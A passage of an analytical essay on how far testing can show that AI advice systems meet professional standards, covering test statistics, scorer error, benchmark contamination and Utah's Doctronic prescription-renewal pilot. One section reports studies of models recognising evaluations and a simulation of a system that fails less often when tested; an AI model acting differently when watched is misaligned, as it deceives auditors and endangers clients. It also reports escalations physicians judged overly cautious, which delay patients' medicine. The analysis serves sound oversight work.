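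The panel's most serious weakness is that it never meets the client, and the file contains only what the adviser found out. If Ben doesn't ask his client about her credit-card debt, the panel can see that he failed to ask but not how much his advice will cost her. An adviser who asks several sensible questions but misses the important one will look even better to the panel than Ben does. The academic doctors in the Kano study had the same problem because they saw only the notes.

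Another professional could interview each client from scratch and add what she learned to the file. The clinic doctors in Kano did something like this, and a company could do the same before releasing its system. But a doctor treats every patient in such a study, so it cannot show what patients would do with the system's advice if they were at home with nobody else to ask.

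## How many cases would it take, and what could the number prove?

Companies have to decide how many cases to run for any kind of test. Regulators do too, as Utah's did when they set review numbers for the state's prescribing pilot. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on assumptions that tests of advice rarely meet.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose a system gives unacceptable advice in a fraction *p* of cases. It passes one case with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 100 cases in a row about 37% of the time, so passing all 100 is poor evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

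To set a limit, statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

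| Clean cases | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but the test cannot show that it is. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely should give a system that has just passed 250 cases only about a 50% chance of passing all of the next 250.

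A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. A company that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and expects one failure would need about 47,000 cases. It should set that number before testing, because extending a test until the system passes makes a false pass more likely.

Less ambitious claims need far fewer cases. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a mathematical study of how regulators could audit AI systems, uses a 5% limit on the failure rate and an audit of 400 cases. A system passes if it fails no more than 11 of them. A system whose true failure rate is 5% or higher has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

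### Cases that resemble real clients

The rule of three applies only to clients like those in the test. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows the operational profile from software engineering. An operational profile lists the requests a system will receive in use and how often it will receive each one.

Counting a system's faults doesn't measure how often users run into them. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every fifty years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Deliberately difficult cases, like Pan and colleagues', are therefore better for finding faults than for estimating a failure rate.

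The mix of cases can change a model's score substantially. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a company's clients asked questions like the first set and the rest asked questions like the second, the company could expect about 87% correct answers. With those proportions reversed, it could expect about 59% from the same model.

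A company can still test rare emergencies more often than they occur, as long as it weights the results to match real use. If emergencies make up 1% of real conversations and 20% of the test, each emergency should count as one-twentieth of a case in the estimate, and every other case as about 1.24 cases.

Whoever describes the clients may also have a reason to describe them favourably. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments in which the company declared its own mix of cases. Systems that were really over the limit had a 0.2% chance of approval when the declared mix was honest, but about a 46% chance when the company could overstate the share of easy cases without penalty. Fining companies according to how far the declared mix differed from their actual traffic removed nearly all of this increase.

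Even a test set that matches the real mix of clients can miss a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose a system fails 15% of the clients in a group that makes up 1% of all clients, and 2% of everyone else. deVadoss calculates that it would pass the 400-case audit about 85% of the time, and the audit would include only about four people from the group. Checking the group properly would take 312 of its members, and a random sample would need about 31,200 clients to include that many. A company could recruit the 312 directly, but only if someone had thought to check that group. For example, neural networks rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, and those patients would have been easy to find once someone knew to look for them.

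### Independence, and systems that change

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if one case's result doesn't help predict another's. Test authors often write a few scenarios and vary the wording. Suppose a company writes 50 scenarios in 20 versions each and the system passes all 1,000 cases. If the system handles every version of a scenario the same way, the company has in effect tested only 50 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

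Most sets of cases fall in between. A common approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. If each scenario has 20 versions and the correlation is only 0.1, then 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 345 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 0.9%. Zhao warns that conversations can also be linked because they come from the same user, follow on from each other or draw on the same retrieved documents.

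The result also applies only to the system that the company tested. In Zhao's account, that system includes the model, its instructions, document retrieval, filters and the software that decides which model answers. A change to any of these can make the old result misleading, which is one argument for approvals that expire.

Testing every new version also gives bad versions more chances to pass. deVadoss simulated 24 successive approval decisions in which about 30% of the versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit, and so should not have passed. With the same test each time, at least one of these versions passed in 23% of the simulations. Halving the permitted chance of a false pass with each decision reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed.

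### When the scorer makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the scorer catches every failure. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are unacceptable, and the scorer catches 80% of those but also fails 2% of the acceptable ones. For 10,000 answers, the results would be as follows.

| | Scorer fails the answer | Scorer passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
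| Acceptable answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The scorer reports a failure rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 80 of the 278 reported failures, about 29%, are real, and the scorer passed 20 bad answers.

These error rates are fairly realistic. The 2026 paper *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* tested a model judge on the simpler task of deciding whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The study estimates that the judge recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others.

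Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Written in terms of failures, it is

*p* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

where *r* is the reported failure rate, *s* the share of bad answers the scorer catches, and *f* the share of good answers it wrongly fails. In the example, (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) gives the true rate of 1%.

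The company has to estimate *s* and *f* by having people check a sample of the answers, and when failures are rare, a small error in *f* changes the corrected failure rate a lot. If the company put *f* at 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 1.6%, and at 2.5% it would be below 0.4%. Measuring *f* to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 answers that people had already checked and judged good. For professional advice, the checkers will also disagree with each other, as HealthBench's physicians did.

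A clean run may be a sign of a faulty scorer. A scorer that wrongly fails 2% of good answers would report about five failures in 250 cases even for a perfect system. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's system for taking food and drink orders. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check failed none of them because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed conditions. The correction is useless here, because a check that never responds to bad answers would report zero failures whatever the true rate was.

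### Cases the system has already seen

A system may pass a case because the question and its answer were in the training data. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) looked for signs of this by showing twelve models only the answer choices from public medical exam questions and asking them to reconstruct each question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. On average, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't.

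This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a capable model can sometimes guess the question from distinctive answer choices. Memory also seems to explain only a small part of the scores, since the largest group of questions for every model was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Removing the answer choices had a much larger effect, cutting average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%.

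Leaked questions are a more serious problem in programming tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that rising scores on that widely used set of programming tasks increasingly reflected how much of it models had seen in training. According to The Decoder, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 4.5, had memorised some of the original solutions. Leading models' pass rate on the replacement set that OpenAI then recommended rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may be real progress, but OpenAI has since audited the replacement for flaws as well.

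A developer can also tune a system towards a test without seeing the answers, by trying many versions and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before launching Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points on the site's scale.

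Testing many versions and reporting only one that passed also undermines the rule of three. If a company tested 20 versions that each failed 1.2% of the time, and their results were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one passed 250 cases without a failure.

Keeping the cases secret helps less than one might expect, because every reported score reveals a little about them. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks, and they acknowledged the risk, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Fresh cases are a better safeguard. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an audit of five competition programs that had passed all twelve scored cases. All five failed on other inputs from the same generator. (Even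 without any tuning, twelve clean cases would leave room for a failure rate of about 22%.)

### Systems that recognise a test

Fresh cases don't help if a system can tell they are tests and behaves better as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen test transcript and a randomly chosen real one, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest was the best at this.

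Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether doing so changes their behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It is unclear how much recognising a test affects the medical, legal or financial advice that models give.

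If it does, the effect on an audit could be large. deVadoss considers a system that fails 6% of real clients but fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. This system would pass the 400-case audit, with its 5% limit, about 74% of the time if it recognised every test case and 0.2% of the time if it recognised none.

deVadoss proposes drawing the audit from real conversations. The auditor decides at random which conversations to examine, locks in the choice before they take place, and reveals it only afterwards. The system then has no way to tell which conversations count. This would also take care of leaked questions and unrepresentative cases, so it is the most convincing design here. But the auditor must be independent of the company and able to judge each answer after the event, and any failures the audit finds will have happened to real clients.

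### Can testing show a very low failure rate?

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made a version of this argument about software in aircraft and similar systems. They said that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates such software needs. By the rule of three, engineers would have to test a flight-control program for three billion hours without a failure to show that it fails dangerously no more than once in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

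A tempting shortcut is to have a second system check the first. If each misses one problem in a hundred, both together might seem to miss only one in ten thousand, but this is true only if they miss different problems. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results suggest that language models often don't. All twelve of their models got the same 107 of 3,076 questions wrong. If the models had made their mistakes independently, there would probably have been no such questions at all, even if every model had been as weak as the worst one. (Errors in the answer key may account for some of the 107.)

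*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) is more optimistic. It argues that many programs built into machines are small enough for engineers to run millions of tests, and that even a rough estimate of the failure rate helps them design the rest of the system. But checking such a program's output is usually much easier than judging advice. At the blind panel's rate of £500 a file, judging 30,000 files would cost £15 million.

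A supporter of testing can reply that a system that gives advice does not need to fail as rarely as aviation systems do. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers make mistakes far more often than once in a billion hours, and a system that matched them would be no worse for clients. If competent humans fail 1% of the time, 300 cases without a failure would show that a system does no worse, provided the other assumptions hold. This is a good reply to anyone who demands near-perfection from a machine, but it depends on knowing how often humans fail.

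Good figures for ordinary practice are hard to find. Nananukul and Kejriwal compare their models with an expert score of 87% on American licensing questions, and the best models beat it by nearly 8 points. But exam scores don't measure how often practitioners make mistakes with patients. The Kano study counted missed diagnoses, but the health workers who missed them were not doctors. Malpractice claims leave out clients who never sued.

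A company would therefore have to measure both sides itself, for example with the blind panel that faulted 12% of human files and 8% of the system's. With 150 files on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in the humans' favour to 11 in the system's, so the result doesn't show which was better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point difference, the company would need about 880 files on each side. At £500 a file, that would cost £880,000, a lot for a small company but affordable for a large one.

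### A low rate and a single client

Even a convincing match with human advisers would not show that the system met the reasonable-practitioner standard. The human advisers themselves fell below that standard in the 12% of their files that the panel faulted. The law does not allow a profession a set percentage of such failures, and each affected client may have a claim.

Suppose the company whose chatbot advised David could prove that its system fails fewer than one client in a thousand. That would be a good reason to expect careful advice before anyone had read his conversation. But if the conversation showed that the chatbot had told him to keep taking ramipril and ignored his swollen lip, the low failure rate would do almost nothing to excuse it. A doctor who made the same mistake could not defend herself by showing that she had treated 999 other patients well.

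The failure rate would matter more if David claimed that the company was careless to release the system at all. Before letting the public use its system, a reasonable company would want to know how often it fails, and a low, well-measured rate would help justify the release. The company would still need to explain what it counted as a failure.

An obstetrician's record shows why that definition matters. On the figures in *Montgomery*, at most about 3 in 10,000 vaginal births to diabetic mothers would involve shoulder dystocia that damaged the nerves of the baby's arm or trapped the cord. A doctor who never mentioned the risk would therefore have about a 93% chance of attending 250 such births without either outcome. If she counted only those outcomes as failures, she would then record none, even though she had withheld a material risk from all 250 mothers.

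## What happened when Utah moved from matched cases to real prescriptions?

Utah's regulators also chose the number 250, requiring doctors to check every renewal an AI system proposed for its first 250 patients before the system could renew prescriptions by itself. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells $39 video visits with doctors. The state has published much of the paperwork, including the company's evidence, the contract, the objections to it and some early data.

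### Five hundred urgent-care visits

Doctronic presented its evidence in a proposal included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The published copy is still titled a draft, but the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The company had compared its system with board-certified clinicians on 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. The company reported no clinical hallucinations (medical facts invented by a model). Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the system's performance better in 36.1% of cases.

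The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases and the treatment plans in only four, so in at least 91 cases the system and the clinician named different illnesses but proposed much the same treatment. This can easily happen in urgent care, where a doctor may give the same advice for several minor infections. The researchers may also have used a loose definition of "aligned".

The study's eight authors include Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who founded and run Doctronic and so have an interest in the result. The figures may still be right, but the proposal mentions no outside check of them.

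A bigger problem is that urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care patient has a new complaint, and the doctor has to work out what is wrong. When David asks for more ramipril, his doctor already knows that he has high blood pressure. She has to find out whether anything has changed since she prescribed the drug, and the change may show up in a blood test result that David has never seen. A system could diagnose 500 sore throats correctly without having to check for such results.

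### What the agreement allows

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and another state regulator can agree to temporarily relax a rule for one company. For twelve months, Doctronic's agreement, which the state's Division of Professional Licensing also signed, lets the system authorise renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, including ramipril, and no controlled substances. Utah can waive only its own rules, but the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

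If David lived in Utah, he would first prove his identity and photograph his ramipril bottle. The system would check the prescription against Surescripts, a network that supplies records of dispensed drugs. It would then ask about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case looks complicated, and David or his pharmacist could ask for a doctor at any point. Because the system asks everyone about side effects, David would not have to think to mention his swollen lip.

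Part 3C of the proposal sets out three phases of review by licensed physicians.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

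The proposal also lists what the company would measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agreed with the system. It sets no minimum for any of these measures, so the office had to decide later what was good enough.

The first phase was also small for such a long list of drugs. By the rule of three, 250 faultless renewals would put the overall failure rate below about 1.2%, but that is little more than one patient per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the condition. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to phase two, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, that makes 2,250 prescriptions. But the list puts ramipril in the same class as cholesterol-lowering statins, which need different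 checks, so ramipril could qualify based mostly on statin renewals.

### Records, remedies and insurance

Section 16(A)(3) of the agreement exempts the system from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers generate and maintain each patient's medical records and make them available to the patient. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, but it did not promise to give patients a copy or to keep the log for any minimum period. A doctor who deals with a patient directly must still meet the usual telehealth rules.

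Under sections 4(D) and 6(B)(3), the agreement does not remove any legal remedy from a patient who is harmed. David could therefore sue Doctronic over a bad renewal, but he might struggle to show which questions he was asked and what he told the system.

Doctronic's terms of service were a further obstacle. In May, months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) objected to a term stating that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The two clauses in the agreement did not address these terms, because they only prevent the agreement itself from limiting a patient's rights. The office proposed removing the malpractice term and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability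 for medical harm.

A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, and the office tells the public that the licensing standards for such professionals "are untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Section 15(D) of the agreement, in which the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the system, serves only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, David's prescription could carry the name of a doctor whom the licensing authority has agreed not to discipline for serving only in that role, though David could still try to sue her.

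Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a report by Politico. The policy does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check its limits or exclusions. It specifies only what the insurer has promised to pay, and a court would still decide what standard of care applied and whether the company had met it. The office says that companies in its pilots must insure themselves or set money aside before they enrol a patient. The agreement Doctronic signed contains no such clause, though it requires the company to have adequate financial resources.

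### The first five months

The system began taking requests around the start of 2026, and in May the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report the main percentages. For every 100 requests, the results were roughly as follows.

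| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 4 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 2 |
| **System escalated the request** | **28** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 19 |
| Physician called the escalation overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians accepted 97%. Physicians called 31% of the escalations too cautious. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but does not give its size. If it contained 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval around the 97% would be about 91% to 99%.

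The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were checking recommendations the system had already made, and it is easier to agree with a recommendation than to make one from scratch. They also judged each recommendation on the information the system had gathered, so, like the blind panel of experts, they could not know what it had missed.

The 97% figure includes renewals that only one of two doctors would have made. That is reasonable in principle, since the law allows competent doctors to differ. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, so the second review could only raise the figure. Had second physicians also reviewed the 66 renewals that the first had approved, they would probably have questioned a few.

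Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. The published percentages are not enough to confirm this. The second physician sided with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, but disputed cases cannot show how often two doctors would agree about an ordinary renewal.

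The unnecessary escalations matter too, because a patient who has to wait for a doctor may run out of medicine. State officials still welcomed the caution and wrote that they "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That may be the right choice, but the 91% would then apply to an earlier version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of the related risk that companies may change a system substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

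About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. It also reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where its system and a clinician disagreed, and had rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to make the system fail found vulnerabilities, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Officials did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because they had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

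### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also disputed that renewals are routine. In their view, a clinician has to reassess the patient at each refill, adjust the dose if needed, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

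The next day, two state officials refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they said it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a licensed physician was checking every renewal. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch.

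This claim is about the physicians as much as the system, so it does not support phase three, when doctors would see at most a tenth of the renewals. It is also too strong for phase one, because the physicians may be as poor at checking a system's advice as the health workers in Kano were.

The board's account may overstate how carefully doctors handle renewals. Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A system that asks about side effects every time could well be more thorough than a tired doctor clearing a queue of requests. Oskowitz went much further, telling Politico that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". No published results support that claim, because nobody compared the system's renewals with ordinary ones.

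The American College of Physicians took a position between suspension and the state's plan. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective, with suitable physician oversight.

### What the system cannot see

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the state's AI office considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain medical records from each patient's usual doctor. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably include blood results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes from a recent visit. In the memorandum, the office gives the example of a doctor who has stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active in the dispensing data.

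Suppose David's doctor had told him to stop ramipril because of his kidneys, and he had misunderstood her. He would still have the bottle, and Surescripts might still list the prescription. If he told Doctronic that he felt fine and had done his blood test, the system could recommend a renewal. A reviewing physician with the same information could reasonably approve it, and the case would count as an agreement in the results.

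The office considered three options. Doctronic could require the patient's records or agreement to a free video visit before renewing a prescription; it could recommend records or a visit but let the patient decline both, with the reason recorded; or it could continue as before. The office chose the second option. It worried that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. It also cited research linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

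The office's main argument was that other prescribers often have no more information than Doctronic's system. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists may dispense a 30-day emergency refill from their own records. American courts now give less weight to such arguments from common practice. The office acknowledged that the comparison was incomplete. A pharmacist meets the customer and may remember him. Missing information also does the most damage in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the system is for.

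The permitted list does not exclude every drug that needs routine laboratory monitoring, although the office thought the remaining risk modest on the grounds that it did. Ramipril is on the list, and British guidance calls for yearly blood tests even in stable patients. Later in the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring blood tests for another drug on the list, the diuretic chlorthalidone, and current laboratory results before some refills of three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also recommended removing flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm, and has since removed both that drug and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines.

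### Compared with the 500 cases

The pilot is much better evidence about renewals than the 500 urgent-care visits were, because it tests the task the system will perform. The patients want their medicine and may play down a side effect to get it, and the system has to collect the facts itself and recognise when to hand a case to a doctor. The proposal included no escalation figures for the urgent-care cases, so readers could not have known that the system would escalate more than a quarter of renewal requests, or that doctors would think nearly a third of those escalations unnecessary.

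The Utah program has so far measured doctors' opinions of the system's decisions, which is closer to a judgment of care than a matched diagnosis is. It has measured much less of what happened to patients afterwards. Doctronic must report a harmful outcome if it becomes aware of one, but a patient who falls ill in the second month of a 90-day supply may go to hospital without telling the company. And since a physician approved every renewal that went out in phase one, the lack of reported incidents cannot be credited to the system alone.

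Utah has set stricter conditions for its newer pilots in which AI systems start treatment, such as one for mild acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Before the company can apply for lighter review, physicians must agree with the system at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and the system must have stopped every time it was required to. These conditions do not apply to Doctronic. If the 95% threshold did, Doctronic's system would fail on the first physicians' agreement rate of 91% but pass on the combined rate of 97%, so a threshold is of little use unless the regulator also specifies how to count agreement.

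The state has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, but no findings seem to have appeared by early October 2026. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began and has shown no sign of moving to phase two since. Its first term ends later in October, and the office has to decide whether to extend it. Meanwhile the programme is growing. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports new pilots for prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, and officials have asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

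The independent evaluators could learn most by checking records outside the company's files. They could take a random sample of patients whose prescriptions the system renewed, obtain their full medical records with their consent, and count how many of those records contained something that should have stopped the renewal.

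## Can passing a test settle in law that the standard was met?

Suppose Utah's independent evaluation goes well, the state certifies a prescribing system, and a patient then sues over a renewal that injured her. At the least, the company's lawyers can offer the certificate as evidence of care, which the court weighs along with the conversation and the expert testimony. They might also argue that it creates a presumption, requiring the court to assume the company was careful until the patient proves otherwise. Or they might argue that the certificate is conclusive. If the court agreed, the patient would lose on breach even if the system had ignored her swollen lip.

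A presumption may add less than it seems to, because a patient who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption matters mainly when the law would otherwise help her, for instance by interpreting the evidence in her favour because the company had deleted its logs. A legislature can also strengthen a presumption by limiting how a claimant can rebut it.

### Custom and official standards

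The usual American rule on custom comes from *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand's case about tugs without working radios. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair measure of care, but wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required."

A court could therefore find that a careful developer would have done more, even if every developer of medical chatbots relied on the same test. The same reasoning can also count against a company that does less than a voluntary standard recommends. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues from the tugboat case that voluntary frameworks for managing AI risk may already carry legal weight, because courts consider what is reasonable, not only what is common.

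American courts treat official standards similarly. Under section 16 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement on physical harm, compliance with a statute is evidence of care, but a court can still find that the defendant should have taken further precautions. A driver who keeps to a 45-mile-an-hour limit in thick fog may be negligent, because whoever set the limit did not account for fog.

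Breaking a safety law has a much stronger effect than complying with one. Under section 14 of the same Restatement, which covers negligence per se, breaking such a law without an excuse is negligent in itself if the law aims to prevent the type of accident that occurred. Speeding can therefore prove that a driver was negligent, even though keeping to the limit doesn't prove that he took reasonable care.

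Legislatures sometimes give compliance more weight. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the product met the mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. The claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld information from the regulator.

Federal approval can even end some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery, and the US Supreme Court held that federal law barred his claims about its design and labelling because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device. The agency spent about 1,200 hours reviewing each application for this type of approval. In 1996, the court had refused the same protection to devices that took a much quicker route to market, which requires only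 substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. Most medical devices that use AI take the quicker route, and general-purpose chatbots have taken neither. Full approval covers only the device, so a patient can still sue a doctor who used it carelessly.

### Australia's list of steps

Section 961B of Australia's Corporations Act requires a financial adviser to act in the client's best interests in relation to the advice. The duty has a safe harbour, meaning that an adviser satisfies it by proving that she took every step on a list (reproduced on AustLII, a free legal database). A fixed test case can show only some of these steps.

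| What the adviser must prove she did | Could a fixed test case show it? |
|---|---|
| (a) Identified the aims, finances and needs the client told her about | Partly, since the question states them |
| (b) Identified the subject of the advice and the client's circumstances relevant to it | Partly, though the test author has usually picked out what is relevant |
| (c) Made reasonable inquiries where the information was apparently incomplete or inaccurate | Only if the author leaves a fact out and accepts a question as the answer |
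| (d) Considered whether she had the expertise, and declined if she did not | Only if declining is an accepted answer |
| (e) Reasonably investigated suitable products, if recommending one was reasonable, and assessed what she found | Seldom, because the question usually lists the options |
| (f) Based all her judgments on the client's relevant circumstances | Only if the author changes the circumstances and checks whether the advice changes |
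| (g) Took any other step that would reasonably be regarded at the time as in the client's best interests | No, because nobody can list these steps in advance |

Section 961B is the best example of a checklist that settles whether an adviser met a duty, but it would be little help to a company with a certificate, because the adviser has to prove what she did for this client. Anna could prove that from her notes, but Ben could not, even if he had passed every examination in the industry. Most of the steps also contain the word "reasonable" or "reasonably", so a court still has to apply a standard to decide whether the adviser took them.

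Following the listed steps does not settle whether the advice was appropriate either. Herbert Smith Freehills' *The best interests duty* describes the steps as a defence that the adviser must prove, and notes that an adviser can meet the duty without it. It also quotes a judge who recorded that section 961B concerns the process of giving advice, while section 961G concerns its substance. An adviser could therefore follow every step and still break section 961G by recommending something inappropriate.

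These duties already cover advice given through a computer program, because the Act as published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2012) treats the person who offers personal advice that way as its provider. A company with complete logs might be able to prove what happened with each client more easily than a human adviser could. It would probably struggle most with step (c), since models often give advice before they have the facts.

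Critics of the safe harbour said it encouraged advisers to tick boxes. Ben could hand every client a questionnaire, file the answers and recommend his usual fund. He would still fail step (f), but his file would look much like Anna's. In 2018 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial advisers, reviewed files in which advisers at five large institutions had recommended in-house products. In 75% of the files, the adviser had not shown that they had complied with the best interests duty. The regulator thought 10% of the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off. The list had evidently not made advisers careful, but the regulator did not expect serious harm from the advice in most of the files that failed to show compliance.

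A royal commission into misconduct by banks and other financial firms then examined the safe harbour. According to *RC proposal for best interests duty pegged as win for advisers* (Brownlee, 2019), Commissioner Kenneth Hayne found that the safe harbour did not stop advisers' interests from overriding their duty, and recommended that a later review consider whether to keep it. That review proposed a new best interests duty with no safe harbour, according to *Quality of Advice Review final report* (Allens, 2023).

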